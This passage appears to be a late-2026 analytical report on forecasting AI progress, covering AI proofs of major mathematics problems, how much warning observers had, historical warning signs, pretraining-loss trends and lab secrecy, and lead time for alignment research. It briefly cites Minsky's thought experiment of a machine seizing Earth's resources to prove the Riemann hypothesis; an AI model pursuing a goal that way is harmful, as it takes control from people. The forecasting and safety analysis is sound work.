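Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes, begins on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's release and ends about six weeks later, on 16 November, with the finished proof. He recognized that the argument was related to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis in a different number system. The method relies on making a function vanish many times over at the same points, and nobody had found a good equivalent of this for whole numbers. Alpöge guided the work toward a setting where an equivalent might exist, and Claude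 supplied much of the construction. As a student, Alpöge had planned to attempt the problem decades later.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the historical half-life of 100 years, one would expect about 0.35 of the 100 to fall in six months, so the pace was roughly 90 times the usual one.

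### The warning three observers had

How much warning this sequence gave depends on what a person was reading and what it took to convince them. Suppose first that someone read only surveys of experts, and would act once the chance of arrival within five years reached a certain threshold. The December 2024 survey gave them no warning because it was not published until September 2026. The expert panel's first report, published on 10 November 2025, gave a 20% chance by 2030, which is about five years. That was high enough for someone with a threshold of 10%, but not for someone with a threshold of 25%.

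Someone who followed the results each month could have taken the May disproof as a sign that famous problems were within reach. A more cautious follower might have dismissed it as a fluke and waited for the ten results in August or, for the Riemann hypothesis, the partial result in October. The table also includes an equally cautious person at OpenAI who saw the work before publication.

| Observer | Convinced by | Warning before Navier–Stokes | Warning before Riemann |
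|---|---|---|---|
| Survey reader, 25% threshold | Nothing in time | None | None |
| Survey reader, 10% threshold | Expert panel, November 2025 | 10 months | None, since the panel's question did not single it out |
| Monthly follower | Erdős conjecture, May 2026 | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| Cautious monthly follower | Ten results in August; partial Riemann result in October | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
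| OpenAI employee | The same results before publication | Somewhat over 5 weeks | 7 weeks |

The triggers were chosen with hindsight, and some of the best-informed outsiders had less warning than the table shows. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, welcomed the Jacobian result in July but said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof with hundreds of steps. OpenAI's partial Riemann result, published 11 weeks later, is 199 pages long. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, pointing to the October result, and then woke up to the news of the proof (Aaronson, 2026, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

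Someone following the field monthly could also have made a rough estimate in August. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried. If each of the six Millennium problems had the same independent chance of being solved in a similar effort, the probability of solving at least one was between 6% and 26%. Millennium problems are harder than most, so the real figure should have been lower, but it would still have been hard to justify predicting that none would be solved until the 2030s.

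Working inside a laboratory gave people limited extra warning. The paper with the partial Riemann result is dated 30 September, six days before its release. An OpenAI employee who knew in early August that the company had already failed on the Millennium problems had a reason, which most outsiders lacked, to doubt that a solution was near. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes another employee, Yu Bai, who expected "an avalanche" after seeing Astra's ten results. Alpöge, at Anthropic, has said he realised only during the work that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. Once he had the proof, people inside the company knew about it four days before everyone else.

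Readers of open forecasting sites could have had a longer warning than any of these people if they had looked at more than the median. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of August 2035 but gave a 27% chance of a date before 2030. In July 2025, a play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, gave a 31% chance. Both forecasts were above the 25% threshold more than a year before the Navier–Stokes result.

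Those forecasts did not point to 2026, however. In April 2026, markets put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem at 17% before 2029 and 33% before 2030, according to Octagon AI. If the 17% is spread evenly over the months from April 2026 to the end of 2028, the chance of a solution by 8 September 2026 was about 3%.

### Two excuses for the forecasters

Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users enter a forecast and never update it, so the displayed date lags behind what an attentive forecaster would predict. He assumes the real expectation for Riemann was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Forecasts on the Millennium question were also slow to change. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median moved only from August 2035 to December 2035. By June, Metaculus listed only 17 forecasters, and they had barely reacted to the disproof of the Erdős conjecture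 in May.

But people who answered from scratch were also far off. The expert panel answered a new question in 2025, and Gasarch gave his estimate of 10 to 20 years in the same year as the proof. Todd had corrected some of his other mistakes by the end of 2025, but he had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-class problem by December 2027 at 7%.

The most extreme example came from a Claude model. When asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A half-life of 100 years implies a 0.08% chance in 40 days, so the model's estimate was slightly below the historical rate without any AI. The estimate also didn't take into account why someone would ask the question.

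The other excuse is that the questions required more than a proof. The Metaculus question required an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The expert panel's question required the Clay Institute to recognize the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, then looks for general acceptance among mathematicians. It recognized the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, seven years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the institute's rule.

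This excuse is partly valid. A solution counts by the end of 2030 only if its authors publish it by the end of 2028, little more than three years after the panel answered. A 20% chance over that period corresponds to about 29% over five years. With this correction, a reader of the survey would have put the chance above the 25% threshold in November 2025 and had ten months' warning instead of none.

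But the rules can't explain most of the error. Subtracting seven years from the researchers' date of 2054 still leaves 2047. In November 2025, the Metaculus page for a question by isinlor (2020) also listed the site's forecast of when the next Millennium problem would be solved, with or without AI. The median was September 2031, almost four years earlier than on the stricter question but still five years too late.

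### Reasons or luck

In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Counting from January 2025, the solution took 20 months instead of 18, a ratio of 1.1. It came from OpenAI rather than DeepMind, but Hassabis evidently had reasons for his estimate. Several groups were getting close to solving the problem, and two mathematicians rushed out work on crucial parts of it shortly before OpenAI's announcement. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of muscling in on their work, which the company denied.

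Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median, and said Hassabis's remark was the biggest influence on his forecast. He had considered whether the remark was a serious estimate or hype, and decided to give it weight. He also thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, because AI tools would not get worse. His method was sound, and anyone who had read the interview could have used it.

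The people who predicted the wave as a whole are harder to credit. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The computer scientist Christian Szegedy warned of a machine "supermathematician" about five years before the Jacobian result. One correct forecast each is too few to show whether they had good judgment or were just enthusiastic about AI in general. Gasarch's 2016 forecast that the Unique Games Conjecture would be resolved by 2026 was almost exactly right, but this was surely luck, because ten years later he had changed his predicted date to at least a decade later.

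The people who were wrong also had reasons, some of them good. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Litt thought models could not sustain work over the months a research problem takes. He was probably right about the models of January 2026, but a problem that has occupied people for decades does not have to take a machine that long. OpenAI got most of its October results in hours, and on Navier–Stokes it used thousands of agents at once.

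Some of the creativity also turned out to be combining known methods. According to Leech and colleagues, the stated contribution of the 199-page paper is making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own favorite tricks in two solutions to very different problems. But Alpöge says his proof of the Riemann hypothesis did contain new ideas, so Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that proving it needed a new insight. They were wrong, though, to infer from the problem's age that the insight was far away.

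### After the surprise: P versus NP

Attention then moved to another Millennium problem, P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. According to the writer Patrick McKenzie, quoted by Mowshowitz, traders in real-money markets raised the estimated chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week.

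They were reacting to more than the Riemann proof. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different. This is an algebraic version of P versus NP, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A day later OpenAI's AI settled how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. That required proving that no faster method exists, which Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected to be much easier than P versus NP.

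Moving from 5% to 50% is justified only if the week's news was 19 times as likely if the answer comes before 2028 as if it doesn't. That is a lot to expect from results on neighboring problems. But 5% was probably too low to begin with. After the October release, 15% would have been easy to defend, and moving from 15% to 50% requires the news to be only about six times as likely.

Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he had no strong view on the new price for 2028 and thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. He objected most clearly to the 16% chance that traders gave, with 37 days of 2026 left, to a verified answer by the end of the year. If the chance were the same every day, a 50% probability before 2028 would imply only 6% for those 37 days. The higher price makes sense only if traders suspected that a laboratory already had a proof. McKenzie stayed out of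 the market partly because he doubted that his sources were better than other buyers'.

Experts are no closer to agreement about P versus NP. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far away. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved a stronger form of the belief that they differ. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, concluded from this that his colleagues should give a little more weight to the possibility that P equals NP, as quoted in Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026). In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, stood by his old prediction that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". The problem was still open in early December.

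## Signs that came before past surprises, and how reliable they were

After each surprise in mathematics, people asked which earlier events they should have taken more seriously. Six kinds of sign are most common: a working version on a small scale, a steep trend in some measurement, the removal of the last known obstacle, a sharp rise in money and staff, insiders who change their behavior or stop publishing, and success on a test named in advance. Each has appeared before technologies that arrived sooner than specialists expected, but also in fields where people then waited decades.

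### Hits and false alarms

| Sign | Hits, and how long before | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Working small-scale version | Langley's unmanned models (1896): piloted flight in 7 years. Lambs cloned from embryo cells (1986): Dolly in 10 years | Laboratory fusion (1958): no grid electricity 68 years later. Self-steering minivan (1995): no public driverless service for 25 years |
| Steep measured trend | Solar panel prices, falling since the 1970s: about 30 years' notice before the 2010 forecasts that missed | Kurzweil's life expectancy trend (2001): the gains never came. Brent's factoring line (2000): 1024 bits due in 2018, still not done |
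| Last known obstacle removed | Steering solved in the Wrights' 1902 glider: powered flight in 14 months. Neutrons from fission (March 1939): first reactor in under 4 years | A laser built to ignite fusion fuel (2009): ignition due by 2012, took 13 years |
| Sharp rise in money and people | Manhattan Project (from 1942): atomic bomb in 3 years. 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes: solved in 88 hours | US fusion budget up sixfold (1972–1977): no power plant. Carmakers' driverless projects of the 2010s: Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 |
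| Insiders change behavior or stop publishing | American physicists withhold fission papers (1940): reactor in about 2½ years, bomb in 5 | Governments keep fusion research secret (until 1958): no power plant |
| Pre-named test passed | AI reaches Olympiad gold standard (July 2025): Navier–Stokes in 14 months, Riemann in 16 | Computer beats the world chess champion (1997): no machine that can do every human job 29 years later |

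These examples come from famous surprises and disappointments, so nobody can calculate rates from them. A sign is useful only if it appears more often when an arrival is near than when it isn't. If a group gives a technology a 16% chance of arriving within five years and will act at 25%, a sign has to be 1.75 times as likely before a near arrival as otherwise to raise that estimate to 25%.

Small working prototypes are probably a weak sign that a capability will arrive soon. Inventors build them on the way to almost everything, including things that take another 60 years, so a prototype mostly shows whether something is possible rather than how soon it will arrive. Funding is also a weak sign, because investors and governments pay for what they already believe in, and a bigger budget largely reflects the forecasts of the people who asked for it. Funding matters more where it directly speeds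 up the work, as it did with Navier–Stokes, but that effort was over within four days.

Of the six signs, the removal of the last known obstacle has the best record, with the capability following one to four years later. But there may be other obstacles that no one knows about yet. After the National Ignition Facility had its laser, physicists spent more than a decade learning to squeeze the fuel evenly enough. Experts also disagree about what the obstacle is. For example, Newcomb thought the obstacle to flight was weight, while Wilbur Wright thought it was balance.

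Several signs together should be more reliable than one, unless they all come from the same enthusiasm. By the 1970s fusion had small working machines, a fast-growing budget and a history of government secrecy, but physicists had no way to keep the fuel hot and dense for long enough. In 1940, by contrast, they already knew that fission released spare neutrons, and most of the remaining work was engineering and obtaining pure materials.

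### The argument that no sign will be enough

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that anyone who waits for a decisive sign of human-level AI will wait too long. He supported this with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. 75% of those who sat alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

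The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their worry while checking how the others react, and everyone mistakes the others' composure for a judgment that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

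He expected AI to show many signs of progress but give no clear signal that human-level AI was near. Skeptics can explain away any achievement by saying that the task was easier than it looked. They will often be right, because the first impressive tasks that machines master, such as chess, tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Most experts also judge how far off a capability is by what they themselves know how to build, but when it arrives depends on whoever knows most. Some leading researchers had written, in effect, that they would believe human-level AI was near once they could see how to build it with existing tools, by which point little time would be left.

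Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd forecast held for the two years, but programs reached 90% later in 2019.

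Two of his historical examples are shaky. Wilbur Wright's "50 years" comes from a self-deprecating story, and Fermi's 90% was an offhand guess. Experts who say "decades" shortly before an arrival may also be forecasting correctly, because if the chance of arrival is the same every year, the expected wait stays the same too. Even so, such a forecast gives no warning that the arrival is near.

### What happened when a named sign appeared

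Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she doubts that alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, or because an institution has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

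She argues that people usually respond to a danger gradually. A few raise a concern early and put up with the embarrassment, others look into it, and opinion shifts. For example, a small group's suspicion that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer led to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and several countries then banned the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few biologists and led to a major conference, despite opposition that lasted until the end.

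These cases are encouraging, but the ozone layer was thinning over decades, so a response could take several years and still be quick enough. That would be much too slow for a capability that seemed doubtful six months before it arrived. Covid is also on Grace's list, but much of the concern about it came after the virus had spread.

Both views got something close to a test in November 2026, when Alpöge announced his proof. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons grade, but the same process might produce uranium that is. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything people can test, including ways of making AI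 better at making AI.

The sign was less precise than this suggests. The best-known older link between the Riemann hypothesis and dangerous AI is a thought experiment credited to Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the proof. It illustrates the danger of a badly chosen goal and doesn't indicate when such a machine might arrive. Naming the hypothesis as a warning sign also didn't establish how much time would remain once it was resolved, or what anyone should do then. Yudkowsky himself says only that the threat may come in the "unpredictably immediate future".

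He also argues that nobody can dismiss this problem as one that happened to be easy for machines, as people once did with chess. That objection is now much less convincing, but about two-thirds of the 100 most-discussed open problems remain unsolved, and Kinniment and colleagues found models much weaker on some tasks that require judgment.

So far Yudkowsky has been right that no sign would produce agreement. Two weeks after the proof, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were still exchanging proposals about what a shared limit on AI development should measure. By then, though, the leading companies had agreed in the White House Accords to set common safety standards, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 10 November, ten days before the proof, Lifland and colleagues had called for a pause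 or a substantial slowdown. They were most alarmed by METR's study of Anthropic, which few people outside the field would have noticed. This looks more like Grace's gradual escalation than a response to a single alarm, though it is too early to tell whether it is fast enough.

### Choosing signs in advance

Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They decide in a calm moment how much smoke should set off the siren and who has to leave, and they could try to do the same for AI.

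In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed several "canaries", warning signs named after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes three of them: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots have clearly met the last of these. Coding agents that plan machine learning experiments arguably meet the first. Driverless taxis have carried the public since October 2020 but still can't go everywhere. Because the descriptions include no score to reach, nobody can say exactly when any of these signs appeared, and all of them could appear without anyone acting on the warning.

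Cremer and Whittlestone offer a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Experts list milestones on the way to some outcome, such as high-level machine intelligence or harm from language models, then together draw a causal graph of which milestones would make others possible. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), the first version of the work, defines canaries as key milestones that underpin several others.

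Suppose experts think that reliable long-term memory would help AI systems run laboratories, manage companies and carry out long cyberattacks, while winning at a new board game would not lead to other capabilities. Memory would then be the better warning sign, even if the game got more news coverage.

A dependency graph records what experts believe about which advances depend on which others, and those beliefs have often been wrong. A graph drawn in 1957 would probably have shown many other capabilities following from chess, because Herbert Simon's generation thought that playing it well took general intelligence. A 1933 graph of the steps toward atomic energy would have left out fission, which nobody had thought of yet.

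AI researchers discussed milestones in 22 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Coding ability came up eight times, often with a reference to METR's time horizon, and gains in researchers' productivity came up three times. One participant would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. These milestones are better warning signs than Etzioni's canaries because they can be measured, although a company would have to publish the productivity figure.

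### From smooth measures to sudden gains

A measured trend would give better warning than a list of feats if people knew which abilities appear at which point on the trend. Researchers have had some success in working this out.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains come from how people score tests. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, solves the problem with probability p^30.

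| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Someone who measured accuracy on single steps would have seen steady progress and could have predicted the jump in correct whole answers. But one wrong step invalidates a proof, so the jump is real for anyone who needs the whole answer. It is also hard to know beforehand how many steps a research problem will take.

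Researchers have also looked for thresholds in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, which is about the same for models of different sizes. Researchers find this threshold by watching a model cross it, which makes it much less useful for forecasting.

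In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear sooner, and extrapolated from the results to predict when it would appear without that training. In the best cases, they could tell whether a model trained with four times as much computing power would have the ability. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so this is about a year's warning or slightly less. The method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

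### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Two days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. If a model gives the pieces that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its loss is

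L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

so better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing the groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

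Calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%. Over a passage of 100 pieces, this small difference compounds to a factor of about ten billion.

Loss normally falls predictably, following a power law as developers increase model size, data and computing power (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). If computing power grows at a steady rate, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last. OpenAI's loss instead began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

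Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about three years at the old rate, or between five and six months at the new one.

It is unclear how much of the speed-up will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The figures fit that account fairly well. The loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the slow line in METR's fit includes a long stall. Averaged over roughly four years, the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is only 2.7 times that.

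Part of the stall may not be real. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, its figures understate progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

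Steep trends can also mislead when they combine separate speedups at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone who watched only the industry as a whole might conclude that the rate of progress had doubled twice and would soon double again.

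Loss also doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. So anyone who relied on loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

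In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as the loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indexes stayed on theirs. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis comes from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

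The most serious objection to using the chart for forecasting is Yudkowsky's point that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss is therefore a reason to expect new abilities, but it gives little indication of which ones. Pachocki's forecast of a transformative capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't fix this, because almost any impressive result would fit that description.

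Pachocki wants to use loss as the kind of alarm Grace describes, one built beforehand. Companies would agree on loss limits and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, because companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

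### Who gets the warning

METR dates the break in the trend of OpenAI's loss to February 2026, seven months before the Navier–Stokes solution and nine before the Riemann proof. People at OpenAI could follow the figures as they came in, but they would have needed a few more models to be sure the trend had changed. Everyone else saw the figures on 22 November, after both results.

Physicists had faced the same conflict over secrecy in 1939. Szilard wanted to keep the neutron measurements secret, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs that spring. American physicists began to hold back papers on fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading Americans had stopped publishing on the subject. He took this as a sign that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to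 say so.

Few people read journals closely enough to notice such signs. Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing on the atomic bomb until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president and 12 weeks before the first test. The public learned of the bomb from the news about Hiroshima, three weeks after the test.

AI companies can use a model for months before they release it. OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open problems before the public could try it, and the company's loss chart includes an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2. Two of the interviewed researchers said it would be a key milestone if companies kept their models internal to gain an edge in research. This would be hard to observe, because companies don't have to announce models they don't release.

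Outside evaluators can narrow the gap only as far as the companies let them. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027 because of METR's study of Anthropic, even though it was heavily redacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and showed that the points also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right. The commentator Nathan Calvin strongly suspected that the unredacted study included Anthropic's loss figures. If so, the public waited about four weeks for them.

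The most recent example comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards, according to The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026). An attentive outsider could have seen this as a sign that insiders were changing their behavior, and would have had three days' notice.

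The companies had good reason to be secretive, since details could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. Pachocki also had to weigh the risk of showing competitors how far OpenAI has progressed. But the joint statement doesn't name the algorithms, so most people who rely on them can't tell which systems to fix first. The companies and Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, say there is no immediate threat, but outsiders can't check that claim.

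## How much lead time alignment work can count on

People who plan alignment research have to estimate from forecasts how many years they will have. One way is to take the median wait forecast by a group of experts and multiply it by the ratio of actual to forecast wait in each earlier case. The table does this for a capability that experts expect in ten years.

| Earlier forecast | Ratio | Wait if the stated median is ten years |
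|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (Wilbur Wright, 1901) | 0.04 | 5 months |
| AI solves a Millennium-class problem (AI researchers, 2024) | 0.06 | 7 months |
| 50% on the MATH benchmark (contest forecasters, 2021) | 0.2 | 2 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb (CIA, July 1948) | 0.23 | 2.3 years |
| First atomic bomb (physicists, 1939) | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| World solar capacity (International Energy Agency, 2010) | 0.3 | 3 years |
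| Survey milestones whose dates have passed (AI researchers) | 0.8 | 8 years |
| First public driverless service (five forecasters, 2012–2019) | 0.8 to 1.6 | 8 to 16 years |
| 768-bit factoring record (Brent, 2000) | About 1 | 10 years |
| AI progress since 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 1.1 to 1.5 | 11 to 15 years |
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | 1.5 | 15 years |
| Computer beats David Levy at chess (McCarthy, 1968) | 2.1 | 21 years |
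| Driverless cars in most American towns (the same five) | At least 2.0 to 4.5 | At least 20 years |
| Machines do any human work (Simon, 1965) | At least 3 | At least 30 years |
| Fusion power on the grid (Bhabha, 1955) | At least 3.6 | At least 36 years |
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 3.9 | 39 years |

If a capability is forecast to be ten years away, a ratio of 0.25, typical of the early arrivals, leaves two and a half years. A ratio of 2 leaves 20 years, and is on the low side for the late capabilities, three of which still haven't arrived.

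### Mixing early and late cases

A planner who doesn't know which kind of case AI will turn out to be can give some weight to each. Suppose that the early cases have a median ratio of 0.25 and that 80% of them fall within a factor of three of it, between 0.08 and 0.75. Suppose that the late cases have a median ratio of 2 and the same spread, from 0.67 to 6. The chance that the capability arrives within t years is then

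P(t) = w × E(t) + (1 − w) × L(t)

where w is the weight on the early cases, and E(t) and L(t) are the chances of arrival within t years if AI is an early or a late case. The results below assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for both kinds of case, and a stated median of ten years.

| Weight on early : late cases | 10th percentile | Median | Chance of at least five years |
|---|---|---|---|
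| 100 : 0 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 21% |
| 80 : 20 | 0.9 years | 3.3 years | 36% |
| 50 : 50 | 1.2 years | 7.1 years | 58% |
| 20 : 80 | 2.4 years | 15 years | 80% |
| 0 : 100 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 95% |

Raising the weight on the early cases from 50% to 80% cuts the median by more than half, but lowers the 10th percentile only from 1.2 years to 0.9. A planner who puts 80% of the weight on the late cases still has a one in ten chance of getting less than two and a half years. With equal weights, using a ratio of 3 for the late cases instead of 2 would raise the median to 8.7 years and leave the 10th percentile unchanged.

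Even if a median forecast of ten years is right, the capability has a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a half, assuming the chance of arrival is the same every year.

But these mixtures combine two sets of famous surprises and leave out ordinary forecasts. In Mullins's audit, only about one forecast in ten came true before 70% of its horizon had passed. By that standard, the 10th percentile for a ten-year forecast is about seven years, and the median is more than 13 because so many of the predicted events had not happened. Most of those forecasts were not about technology. Still, a planner would expect to have time for a full research program if they relied on the audit, but not if they relied on the early arrivals.

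### Which cases AI resembles

The best argument that AI capabilities will arrive earlier than experts expect is the recent record. Since 2021, the expert groups whose median forecasts are usually quoted have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, sometimes by a factor of four or five. Software experiments are also quick to repeat, and AI, unlike a fusion reactor or a car, now does some of the work of improving itself.

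History gives some support to the arguments that human-level AI will arrive late. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong, although only forecasts of early dates could have failed by now. Computers have also achieved things that looked like the last step before general intelligence, such as beating the world chess champion, but decades more work followed. A machine that can replace people in every occupation also has to handle rare situations, and difficulty with these delayed driverless cars.

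Much of this disagreement goes away once the capability is specified. The 2026 mathematics results are a better guide than robotaxis to AI that speeds up research inside a laboratory, where failed attempts have minor consequences, while robotaxis are the better guide to AI that outperforms professionals in every office job. Alignment researchers need to be ready for whichever comes first, so they should give more weight to cases where a capability arrived early than someone planning for job losses would.

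The choice of ratio should also depend on who made the forecast. The low ratios come mostly from outsiders who relied on old trends or known methods, and many of the high ones come from people promoting their own projects. The CIA's error about the Soviet bomb, for example, is little reason to divide a company leader's two-year forecast by four.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The definition required a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and,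 if that happened, a median date of 2050.

The date is later without the condition. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. A company could also have such a system for some time before selling it and before the panel agreed on what it was.

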